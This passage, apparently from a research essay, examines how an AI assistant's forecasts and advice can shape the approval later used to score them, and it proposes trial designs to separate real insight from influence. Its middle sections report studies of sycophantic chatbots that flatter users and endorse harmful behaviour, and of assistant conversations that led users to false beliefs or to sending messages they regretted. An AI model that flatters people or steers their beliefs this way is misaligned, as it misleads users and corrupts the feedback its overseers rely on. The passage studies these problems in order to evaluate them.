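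The model's average AUC for distinguishing a person's more regretted sessions from their other sessions was 0.74. With phone data alone it was 0.73, so the watch added very little on average. The model reached an AUC of at least 0.70, the researchers' standard for using it on an individual, for only 5 of the 19 people with enough watch data. People tended to regret sessions at night and sessions that came after they used a work app.

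Regret depended much less on how long a session lasted than on the gap between the time people had meant to spend and the time they thought they had spent. The phone can measure the session's length, but it has no record of how long the person meant to spend unless they state it. Someone who opens an app at midnight meaning to spend five minutes may also know quite well that they will stay longer.

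Ahmed and colleagues compared forecasts with and without the watch, but no published study of regret, including regret over larger decisions, seems to have scored a model's forecasts against people's own. *Struggling with a hard life choice?* (Gupta, 2026) describes chatbots that help people who are stuck on a decision by playing an older version of them.

Asking people to forecast their regret before they open an app could also change what they do. Ahmed and colleagues cite a field experiment with 280 people in which a short pause before an app opened, with the option to cancel, reduced openings by 57% over six weeks. A question about regret might have a similar effect, and people would never rate the sessions they skipped.

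## How predictions and advice change the verdict they are scored on

Suppose the assistant advises our job-seeker to turn down the job in the other city. They stay where they are, and two years later they say it was the right choice. The assistant partly produced this verdict, because its advice helped decide which life the person was judging and may also have affected how they judged it. The verdict therefore doesn't prove that the assistant knew what was good for them, though its developers could count it as proof.

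The person may have approved because the assistant understood them, because they would have been content with either life, or because choosing to stay made them like it. A follow-up survey would record the same answer in all three cases.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

Computer scientists study a general form of this problem called performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it is about. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such a prediction can make itself false as well as true. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely.

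Machine learning normally assumes that outcomes come from a fixed distribution, whichever model the developers use. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with a distribution D(θ), where θ stands for the numbers that define the model. Each model has its own distribution because people react to its predictions, or to decisions based on them. A model's performative risk is its expected error on the outcomes it helps to bring about:

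performative risk of θ = expected loss of θ on outcomes drawn from D(θ)

The loss can be any measure of error, such as the squared difference between forecast and outcome.

A model is performatively stable if no other model would better predict D(θ), the outcomes that occur once the model is in use. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower performative risk, with each model scored on the outcomes its own use would produce. Developers can check stability with the data they have, but optimality is harder to check because it depends on how people would have reacted to models that nobody released.

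Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same mathematics applies to the job-seeker. Suppose two equally common kinds of people move to another city. Without a forecast, 70% of the first kind and 30% of the second would later endorse the move. The model can tell the two kinds apart and shows each person a forecast. Every 10 points above 50% in the forecast raises the person's chance of endorsing the move by 2 points, and every 10 points below 50% lowers it by 2.

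| Forecast for the first kind | Share who then endorse the move | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The forecasts for the second kind mirror these, so the errors are the same. If the developers start by forecasting 70%, they will observe that 74% endorse the move. They retrain the model to forecast 74%, observe about 75%, and eventually settle on 75%. That model is stable and perfectly calibrated, and the developers could not tell from the data that it had influenced anyone. The optimal model forecasts 83%, which is too high, but the exaggeration makes people more predictable, which lowers the model's error.

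The influence also distorts a comparison with self-forecasts. Suppose that, before seeing the model's forecast, people of the first kind privately gave themselves a 70% chance of endorsing the move, and people of the second kind gave themselves 30%. These self-forecasts would have been exactly right if nobody had been shown the model's forecast. But on the outcomes that the stable model produces, the self-forecasts have an error of 0.190, slightly worse than the model's 0.188.

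The gap is small here because the influence is weak, and it would disappear if forecasts had no effect. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models are close together under certain mathematical conditions. Without those conditions, retraining can settle on the model with the highest performative risk, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases where this happens.

### Forecasts that stay true once announced

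The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible, because people would react to them and make them false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a public forecast can influence people and still be right.

The idea behind the proofs is simple for a single percentage. Let g(p) be the share of people who do something after hearing a forecast that a share p will do it. The forecast stays true if

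g(p) = p

Since g(p) is a share, it is at least 0 when p is 0 and at most 1 when p is 1. If it changes without sudden jumps, it must therefore equal p for some forecast from 0 to 1. Suppose people dislike being predictable, so that g(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. Announcing a forecast of 90% then makes it wrong, because only 45% of people act as predicted, while a forecast of 60% comes true because g(0.6) = 0.6.

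These results showed that such a forecast exists but not how to find it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a learning algorithm can always find one efficiently, even if people's reactions change abruptly with the forecast. The forecasts may have to be partly random. For example, a contrarian might refuse whenever the forecast chance of "yes" is above 50% and agree otherwise. A forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 49.9% and 50.1% will see "yes" half the time, so the forecasts are right on average but useless for predicting any particular choice.

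Perdomo also shows that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated on the outcomes it influences yet explain none of the variance in them. In the extreme case where people adopt whatever forecast they hear, 80% of those who hear "80%" later endorse the choice, and 50% of those who hear "50%" do. Every possible forecast is then perfectly calibrated. Without knowing anything about the people, a model could give everybody 50% and explain none of the variance, or give everybody 100% and always be right.

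### Ratings that move towards the prediction

Experiments can test how far real people resemble these imaginary ones. Research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, gives the clearest evidence that a prediction can pull the answer used to score it closer. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Cosley and colleagues as evidence that personalised systems can unduly influence users. In that study, users of the film site MovieLens re-rated films. The site sometimes showed them a false prediction, above or below their original rating, and their new ratings tended to move towards it.

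Adomavicius and colleagues found a similar effect in 2013 with people who rated a television programme immediately after watching it. Beforehand, some were shown a high rating and others a low one, presented as the system's prediction of how much they would like the programme. The ratings were arbitrary, but those shown the high one reported liking the programme more. The effect is therefore not limited to films that people barely remember.

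A simple calculation shows what this does to a model's score. Suppose that people's reported liking moves a fraction k of the way from what they would otherwise have said to the displayed prediction. Then

apparent error = (1 − k) × real error

If k is 0.3, a prediction that is one star too high will look only 0.7 stars too high. Its squared error falls by about half, from 1 to 0.49, although the model has no new information about the person.

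False information about one's own body can have a similar effect. In 1966 the psychologist Stuart Valins had male students look at photographs of semi-nude women while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. They found a woman more attractive if the false heartbeat had changed during her photograph, and the preference was still detectable weeks later. This is a problem for Harari's example of a system that scores someone's anger at 6.8 out of 10. If the person sees the score and then agrees that they are angry, the system may have been right, or the score may have changed how they interpreted their feelings. Some experiments on choice blindness have found that altering people's questionnaire answers can also shift their political attitudes.

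### Choices that move away from the prediction

People may take a film rating as information about the film, but a forecast of their own choice can feel like a limit on their freedom. Psychologists call the urge to resist such a limit reactance.

Gorny and colleagues describe an early test of this by Hannah and others in 1975. Participants took a personality test and then chose repeatedly between two card designs. Partway through, the experimenters said they had predicted the remaining choices with low, medium or high accuracy. People told the accuracy was medium or high went against the predictions more often than those told it was low. The experimenters had invented the accuracy figures, and participants received the same payment whether or not they went against the predictions.

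Gorny and colleagues trained a model on about 15,700 earlier decisions in the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to share with a stranger. The model used facts such as age, sex, income and religion to predict whether each of 754 new participants would give 0–25%, 25–50% or 50–100% of £2 in real money. Some participants saw their prediction before deciding, while a control group heard about the model but saw no prediction.

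The control group gave 35.8% on average, and people who received a prediction directly from the model gave 31.5%, a statistically significant difference. But people who had seen a prediction were not significantly further outside their predicted range than the control group. Someone who would have given half the money could give 40% instead and still confirm a prediction of 25–50%. A score based on these ranges would therefore have missed most of the change.

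It is also unclear whether the participants were rebelling against the prediction. Some people in a third group learned that a human expert had tested the model, found it unhelpful and decided not to show them its prediction. They gave even less, about 29%, although they had seen no prediction to resist. But in an exploratory analysis, people who scored high on a reactance questionnaire went further below their predicted range after seeing a prediction. This fits with rebellion, but the effect is less certain than the main result.

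The model may also have been too weak to feel threatening. It was right about 62% of the time, which the researchers told participants was 85% better than random guessing. But by their own rough figures, about 70% of the data fell in the middle range, so predicting that range for everyone would have been more accurate. A forecast from an assistant that had two years of someone's conversations might provoke a stronger reaction, or the person might trust it more and follow it.

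### Liking what one has chosen

Advice can also affect the later verdict because choosing an option can make people like it more. In a 1956 experiment, the psychologist Jack Brehm had women rate household appliances, choose one of two as a gift, and rate them all again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen appliance and fall for the rejected one. Psychologists call this choice-induced preference change, and a common explanation is that people want to feel they chose well. If it also happens with jobs and cities, an adviser who persuades someone to stay at home will gain some endorsement just because the person stayed.

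In 2010 Chen and Risen showed that the usual way of measuring the effect was flawed. A rating is an imperfect measure of how much someone likes a thing, and a choice gives more information about their preferences. Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 for a toaster and 5 for a lamp, but at first she happens to rate both 5.5. She chooses the toaster because she likes it better, and later rates the toaster 6 and the lamp 5. The gap between her ratings has grown from 0 to 1 without any change in her preferences.

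Chen and Risen tested this by having people rate the items twice before choosing. The ratings still moved apart in the direction of the later choice, which couldn't have caused the movement, so some of the effect in earlier studies must have been an artefact.

Later experiments suggest that not all of it was. In 2010 Sharot and colleagues had people choose between holiday destinations they believed were flashing on a screen too quickly to see. The screen had shown nonsense, and the researchers then told people which destination they had supposedly picked. People's ratings of that destination went up, although the choice could not have revealed any earlier preference. The ratings did not go up when a computer had supposedly made the choice. A person may therefore become fonder of the result of a decision if they feel they made it themselves than if they feel the assistant made it.

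Chen and Risen's criticism also applies to studies of advice. Many people who follow advice to stay at home probably leaned that way already. Their later approval of staying may come from a preference they had before the assistant said anything.

### Following advice and approving of it

A trial by Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute shows how easily approval could mislead. Three-quarters of people reported following GPT-4o's personal advice, but 59.5% of a control group also reported following advice from a conversation with the chatbot about hobbies and interests.

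Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked people whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who said they had followed it gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not. The gap was almost the same in the control group, which got advice about hobbies (0.98 points), as among people who got advice about their personal problems (1.00), so it is not good evidence that GPT-4o had understood those problems.

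In both groups, the people who followed the advice also reported greater improvements in well-being. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who were ready to change something in their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Some participants may also have reported what they thought the researchers expected. Overall, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group immediately afterwards, and no better at the follow-up.

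Some participants' chatbots had access to their background and their answers to questions about the problem. These participants followed the advice slightly more often than those whose chatbot had no such information (77.7% against 73.6%), and had slightly better well-being at the follow-up. This is some evidence that the information helped, and it is stronger evidence than approval because the researchers decided at random whose chatbot had the information. But even the participants with personalised advice did no better than those who had talked about hobbies.

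People weren't noticeably more cautious when more was at stake. More than 60% reported following advice that the researchers' automated system had classed as high-stakes. An assistant that is wrong about an important decision could therefore still determine what many people do, and so which life they end up living and later judging.

Users' approval can also grow without the assistant learning anything about them. Over the five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, participants came to find the assistant more competent and useful, felt closer to it, and became more willing to take its advice. This happened in the two groups with personalised assistants and also in the group whose assistant kept no information about them. A company that measured only its users' growing satisfaction could easily mistake the effect of repeated use for the effect of knowing them better.

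After the first session, people with personalised assistants were less willing to take the advice than the control group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant may feel intrusive if it appears to know someone too soon. But one of the two personalised assistants had no earlier conversations to draw on at that point, only instructions to personalise its answers, so people may have been reacting to its manner instead of to any information it had about them.

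### Flattery

If people approve of advice because it agrees with them, they will give higher ratings to an assistant that repeats their view. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested this with people who sought advice about conflicts with others. Participants rated a flattering model's answers as better than those of a less flattering one, trusted the flattering model more and were more likely to say they would use it again. They also became less willing to repair the conflict.

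The flattering model's answers were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. Users therefore gave higher ratings to advice that left out something they needed to know. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports that the research, led by Myra Cheng, appeared in *Science* in March 2026 and that chatbots tended to go along even with harmful or illegal behaviour.

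A small change in a model's instructions can alter how much it agrees with the user. According to Stanford University (2026), Cheng's team found that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical. The job-seeker could therefore get a more or less encouraging answer from a model that has the same information about them.

Flattery may also affect what people do, though the evidence is weaker. In the British trial, Luettgau and colleagues found no clear link between a general measure of the chatbot's sycophancy and whether people followed its advice. When they separated the measure into parts, they found that people were more likely to follow advice from conversations with more flattery. This result was exploratory, and people already inclined to follow the advice may have invited more praise.

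### Approval and regret in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for signs of what they call disempowerment. These were conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

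The researchers then examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

The pattern changed when the transcript contained signs that harm had occurred. Users who had acted against their values or accepted judgements that were not their own gave ratings well below average, though users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more positive ratings than average. In about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, often to partners or relatives. Many regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

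In another group of about 50 cases, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other false stories, and some had ended relationships or confronted people as a result. Most of the users in this group still believed the stories and expressed no regret. A test based on endorsement would count their cases as successes for the assistant. Users expressed regret mainly when they could see what had gone wrong, for example when a message did not sound like them or a partner stopped replying.

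These numbers are limited because the researchers saw single conversations, so they could detect regret only if the user came back to the same one and expressed it. The classifiers also counted expressions of regret among the signs of harmful actions, which partly explains the low ratings in those cases. People who rate conversations may differ from other users, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

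Approval also influences how companies build the next model, because developers often train assistants using scores from a preference model, which is trained to predict which answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had it score up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest made such replies neither much more nor much less common. The preference model therefore did not reliably discourage disempowerment, though it did not reward it as strongly as users' raw ratings might have suggested.

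### Persuaded by a description of oneself

A model can also change people's opinion of themselves by explaining how it reached its conclusions. In *AI and My Values*, 20 participants chatted with a bot for about a month and then, in a long interview, saw what a language model had inferred about their values and why. By the end, 13 were convinced that AI can understand human values.

The participants included the man whose concern for national security the model had rated far lower than he did. The model's explanation was that he did not seem to think about the subject. When he read this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." But the topic had never come up in his chats. The researchers treat his reaction as an example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. If they had asked him to rate his concern again then, the model's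 own explanation might have improved its score.

Other participants may have learned something real. One woman rated caring for nature 5 out of 6, while the model gave it a 2 for her. She thought the 2 was partly fair, because she cared a lot about nature but did little to protect it. Another participant realised that she had misread some of the questions and that the model's answers fit the correct reading.

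Persuasion and discovery look much the same from the outside, because in each case a person sees the model's account, changes their mind and agrees with it. To tell them apart, researchers need evidence that the account could not have affected, such as a record of how the woman spent her time and money before she read it. The man's opinion of national security would be harder to check, because people can value something they rarely think about.

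### How much approval is worth

Approval is evidence of insight only if a model with insight receives more of it than a model without. This can be written as a ratio:

strength of the evidence = chance of approval if the model has insight ÷ chance of approval if it does not

Suppose 90% of people approve of advice from a model that understands them, and 80% approve of advice from one that does not. Approval is then only about 1.1 times as likely (0.9 ÷ 0.8) when the model understands the user. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the model understood a particular user should raise that only to about 53% after the user approves. If flattery raises approval of the second model to 95%, the same approval should instead lower the estimate slightly, from 50% to about 49%.

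Even a survey of a thousand users that precisely measured 90% approval wouldn't show what share would have approved of a model that knew nothing about them. The hobby conversations in the British trial and the assistant without memory in the Google DeepMind experiment were useful because they provided such a comparison.

Disapproval is more informative in the first example, where it is twice as common for the model without insight. But people can also object to something true. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their chat histories. The users reacted more with curiosity than with distress, but most found at least one inference uncomfortable. Some of these inferences were wrong or gave a distorted picture of them. Others were correct, but the users wanted them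 hidden or did not think the system needed the information. Researchers who counted every objection as a mistake would have marked those correct inferences as wrong.

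## Study designs that separate foresight from influence

People may approve of advice because it suited them or because it influenced them. To tell which, researchers can change who hears the advice, what it is based on, who makes the choice, or what they use to judge the advice. Each change removes only some of the assistant's influence.

### Sealed forecasts and withheld advice

A sealed forecast is one that researchers record but hide from the person, and from anyone who could influence them, until the outcome is known. Nobody can react to a forecast they haven't seen, so it cannot become a performative prediction. But an assistant that forecasts our job-seeker will stay at home can still steer them towards staying if it keeps discussing the job with them. The forecast should therefore come from a separate copy of the model that never talks to the person. Even then, a sealed forecast can't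 show whether the model's advice would have helped.

Researchers can measure a forecast's influence by recording a forecast for everyone and showing it to a random half. In the earlier example, where the model settled on a forecast of 75%, only 70% of the people who never saw the forecast would have endorsed the move, which would have revealed the five-point error.

*Performative Power* (2022) defines a general measure of such influence: the average distance between what people do and what they would have done if a company had acted differently, taking the possible action that moves people most. In search advertising, for example, showing an advert in first place instead of second brought 0.0048 more clicks per showing, a rise of 21%. Comparing average outcomes gives only a minimum for this measure, because opposite effects cancel out. If advice leads 20 people in 100 to endorse a choice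 they would otherwise have regretted, and leads 5 to regret one they would have endorsed, the endorsement rate rises by 15 points although the advice affected 25 people.

Randomly withholding advice shows how much difference the advice made, but not why. People may benefit because the advice suited them, or because any advice would have made them feel surer of their choice. *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages* shows how much the apparent benefit of tailoring depends on the comparison. In all six studies that compared tailored messages with no message or one on another subject, the tailored messages significantly increased exercise. Only one of the six studies that compared them with generic messages about exercise found a significant advantage for tailoring.

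### Sham advice

To find out whether advice works because it fits the person, researchers can give some people sham advice, which the model bases on someone else's profile. The same control appeared earlier as a check on accuracy, but here the person receives the advice and acts on it. Real and sham advice should have the same length and tone, and researchers should present both as equally personal.

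The presentation matters because people respond to believing that something was made for them. In *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*, 102 adults received painful heat on the forearm while a machine supposedly reduced the pain with an electric current. Those who believed the machine was adjusted to their genes and physiology reported more relief than those told only that it worked in general.

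Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Group | Share who later endorse their choice |
|---|---|
| No advice | 70% |
| Sham advice | 85% |
| Real advice | 88% |

Of the 18-point rise, 15 points come from receiving any advice and 3 from advice fitted to the person. A trial without the sham group would measure only the total, and the company could attribute all of it to the model's knowledge of its users.

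Detecting those 3 points takes a large trial. For an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of people needed is

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two endorsement rates. For 85% and 88%, this gives 7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0009, or about 2,030 people in each group. Detecting the 18-point difference between real advice and no advice takes only about 77 per group, so the misleading comparison is also much cheaper.

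Researchers could randomize fewer people by having the model write both real and sham advice for everyone first, then randomizing only those for whom the two recommend different options. Real and sham advice will often recommend the same option. If they do so for 60% of people, and if only the recommendation matters, the whole difference in endorsement comes from the other 40%, among whom it is 7.5 points. With endorsement rates of 80.5% and 88% among those people, the trial would need about 370 people per group, but researchers would have to screen about 1,800 to find them.

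A difference as small as 3 points is realistic. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* estimates that matching political adverts to people's personalities would persuade about 2,490 more people in every 100,000, or 2.5 points. The UK trial of GPT-4o's advice by Luettgau and colleagues also resembles the invented example, although it measured whether people followed the advice. The rate of following advice was 14 points higher for advice on a personal problem than in the hobby group, and giving the model people's details added another 4 points. But even without those details, the model learned something about people from the conversation.

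Sham advice can also make real advice look better than it is, because the wrong profile may do harm. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write political messages for individual readers. Some readers got a message based on their own characteristics, some got one based on false characteristics, and others got the best message the model could write for anybody. These are the increases in support compared with a control group, in percentage points:

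| Message | Support for NATO | Average of four issues |
|---|---|---|
| Based on false characteristics | 0.96 | 3.12 |
| Based on the reader's characteristics | 5.62 | 4.83 |
| Written for anybody | 8.37 | 6.20 |

Averaged over the four issues, accurately targeted messages did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from messages based on a false profile or no profile. On NATO, however, they were significantly more persuasive than those based on a false profile but significantly less persuasive than those written without one. If the researchers had compared only the accurate and false profiles on this issue, they could have concluded that knowing the reader made the messages more persuasive. A trial of advice therefore needs a group that receives good generic advice as well as a sham group.

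### A bank trial with 330,000 customers

Even a very large trial can leave out the comparison that matters. *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a September 2026 working paper by researchers at the consultancy Oliver Wyman and Columbia Business School. In two field experiments with about 330,000 customers, a bank compared its usual messages with messages chosen with the help of digital twins, which the researchers built from customers' account and spending data.

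The twins' messages led 6% more customers to take a credit card and 25% more to move their salary payments to the bank. These are relative increases, so a rise from 4% to 5% of customers would count as 25%. The credit card result was only marginally significant.

Customers in the twin group also received more varied messages than customers in the other group. The variety might have produced some or all of the increase, so the comparison can't show how much the twins contributed. The bank could have found out by adding a third group and choosing each member's message with another customer's twin. Those messages would have been just as varied, but not fitted to the people who received them.

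Oliver Wyman funded the research and employs its first 12 authors. The study measured whether customers accepted an offer, so even a trial with the missing group would have shown only that the twins helped the bank persuade people, not that accepting was good for them.

### Contrary advice and assigned choices

Researchers can also test contrary advice, which keeps the person's profile but reverses the recommendation. If the model would recommend that a job-seeker stay, it instead makes the best personal case for leaving. This advice still draws on information about the person, which sham advice leaves out. If people are just as satisfied after contrary advice, the model can persuade them, but the study hasn't shown that it can tell what is good for them.

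Comparing the model's advice with contrary advice takes fewer participants than comparing it with a coin. In the earlier example, where the model scored 92% and a coin 90%, the model's reversed advice would score 88%, because it would suit only 8 of the 20 people for whom the advice mattered. Detecting the difference between 92% and 88% takes about 880 people per group, compared with about 3,200 for the difference between 92% and 90%. However, the model's arguments may be less convincing for the option it would not have chosen, and half the participants receive advice that the model predicts will be worse.

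Researchers can remove the adviser's influence on the choice by assigning the option at random, as Levitt did with a coin. Before the toss, they would record the model's recommendation for each person without telling anyone, so that it can't affect how people feel. The toss would match the recommendation for about half of the participants, and the researchers could compare those participants' later verdicts with everyone else's. The researchers should also score a simple rule such as "everyone should make the change" to check whether the model does better.

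People often ignore the result of a coin toss. In Levitt's study, the toss shifted people's choices by only 11 percentage points. If following the recommended path improved endorsement by 10 points, a coin with that little influence would produce a difference of about 1.1 points between the groups, and the trial would need roughly 80 times as many people as one with full compliance. Random assignment also doesn't show how people would have judged a life they felt they had chosen themselves.

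### Independent records and long delays

If advice can change how people describe their lives, researchers can measure an outcome that doesn't depend on self-report. *The State of Digital Interventions for Demand Generation*, a review of digital health campaigns, describes two trials that did this. In Zambia, researchers checked clinic records to see whether men were more likely to be circumcised if they received text messages tailored to their intentions. In Iran, researchers measured long-term blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. Both trials compared tailored messages, generic messages and a control group, and neither found a difference among the three.

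A blood test is a good way to judge diabetes treatment because nearly everyone agrees that the aim is to lower blood sugar. An employer's records can show that the job-seeker kept the job, but not that keeping it was good for them. The assistant may also have affected the outcome, for instance by encouraging them to stay in a job they wanted to leave.

Measuring outcomes later reduces the effect of a conversation's immediate appeal. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared an AI model that tried to form a relationship with its users with one that avoided doing so. The first improved people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points, but the benefit shrank over repeated sessions and their long-term well-being did not improve. A trial that ended after the first conversation would have favoured the relationship-seeking model despite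 its lack of lasting benefit.

*RLHS* (2025), a paper on training AI models with human feedback, explains that immediate ratings of advice mislead because people rate the future they expect, and the model may have influenced that expectation. It proposes showing people a simulated outcome before they rate the advice. This is practical for training, but a test of the claim needs real outcomes, because the simulation is also a model's prediction. Even with real outcomes, the advice will have affected which outcome the person experienced and can rate.

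Long trials also lose participants. Luettgau and colleagues lost about 5% of theirs over two to three weeks, and Akbulut and colleagues lost just under 10% in their five-day Google DeepMind experiment. Neither team found that dropping out was more common in one group than another. But in the invented example, losing even 5% of each group could reverse the result. If 88% of those who answer approve of the real advice and all the missing people disapprove, the true approval rate is 83.6%. If everyone missing from the sham group approves, that group's true rate is 85.8%. To rule out such a reversal without assuming anything about the missing people, the researchers would have to lose fewer than 3% of each group.

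### A protocol for the job offer

A full trial would recruit people who have a real job offer in another city, are nearly undecided, and have used an assistant for at least two years. Before the trial began, the researchers would publish the model version, its instructions, the questions, the follow-up dates, the scoring rules, and the smallest difference that would count as a success. The company could not update the model during the trial, because the researchers would then be testing two different models.

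Each person first learns how often people who move for a job leave it within a year. They write down which option they prefer, without the assistant's help. They then forecast how they would rate their life after two years if they took the job and if they stayed, and how likely they would be to endorse each choice. They also estimate their chance of still holding the new job after 12 months if they take it.

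Before receiving any advice, the person then writes down which verdict will apply to them. The assistant takes no part in the choice.

A separate copy of the model forecasts the same outcomes and makes a recommendation. Both are sealed before a computer randomly assigns each person to receive no advice, generic advice, sham advice or real advice. Those who receive advice get it once, in writing, and remain free to choose. Their usual assistant doesn't discuss the offer with them again. Interviewers who don't know the group assignments contact all participants after six months and two years, and employment records show who kept the job.

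| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Without advice, the model's forecasts are more accurate than self-forecasts corrected for optimism | For the prediction reading |
| The model's forecasts add no information to the self-forecasts, in a trial large enough to detect it | Against the prediction reading |
| The model's forecasts are accurate only among people it advised | Its accuracy came from influence |
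| Real advice leads to better verdicts than no advice, generic advice and sham advice | For a benefit from knowing the individual |
| Real and sham advice do equally well, in a trial large enough to detect a difference | Against a benefit from knowing the individual |
| Real advice beats sham advice but not generic advice | The wrong profile may have done harm |

If people did better with the model's advice than with sham advice, that would show that the advice drew on useful information about them, but not that it was better than their own judgment. To test that, researchers would also need to study people whose own preference differs from the model's recommendation. They would randomly assign half to receive the model's advice and half to receive equally personal advice in favour of what they already preferred. If the first half did better by the standard they had accepted, the model's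 recommendations would have been right more often than people's own preferences where the two differed. Flattery could make the second half more likely to endorse their advice, so researchers should rely more on life ratings and independent records than on endorsement.

The trial would need more than 8,100 people to complete it, with 2,030 in each of the four main groups. The UK trial recruited 2,302 people in total, and participants did not need a job offer.

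### Ethics and the limits of minor choices

People given sham advice may make a major decision based on facts about a stranger. Luettgau and colleagues wrote that it would be "ethically very challenging" even to vary how serious people's problems were or how much was at stake in the advice. Their participants often followed high-stakes advice, so researchers can't assume people would ignore a bad recommendation.

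Sham advice may be defensible. If nobody knows whether personal advice is better than generic advice, the sham group may not be losing anything, and companies already give personal advice to millions of people without such a test. This defense is weaker for contrary advice, which the model has already rated as worse, and for sham advice that conflicts with something the researchers know about the person, such as a sick relative who needs them at home.

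Participants could agree beforehand to a chance of receiving advice that isn't based on their own data. Medical researchers face a similar problem with placebos, and *Informing Adults With Back Pain About Placebo Effects* tested a website that explained what placebos are, how they work and what harm they might do. Telling participants that their advice might not be based on their data would probably make them more sceptical of all the advice, so the trial might underestimate how strongly an ordinary assistant influences its users.

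Deciding when to give participants the full explanation is harder. Akbulut and colleagues told all their participants afterwards which group they had been in, including those who had left early, and let them have their data deleted. In a two-year trial, someone who learned only at the end that their advice was a sham would already have moved or stayed. Telling them sooner would change the verdict the researchers wanted to measure.

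Filters for dangerous advice offer only partial protection. In the UK trial, an automated filter replaced potentially harmful messages before they reached anyone. About 1% of participants would otherwise have seen at least one such message. But such a filter checks for advice that would be harmful in general. It would let "Take the job" through even if that was wrong for a particular person because their sister was ill.

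Ethics committees may therefore allow sham and contrary advice only for minor choices, such as which film to watch or evening class to try. These are also easier to study, because each person can make many of them and judge the results within days. But minor choices reveal less about major decisions. People can learn from a bad film and choose differently next week, and a film rarely changes the values they judge it by. A model could also be good at minor choices because it has seen hundreds of the person's earlier ones, but have no record of them ever moving to another city.

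Researchers can still study major decisions with sealed forecasts, or by randomly varying whether the assistant has access to the person's history. Neither design requires giving anyone advice based on a false profile.
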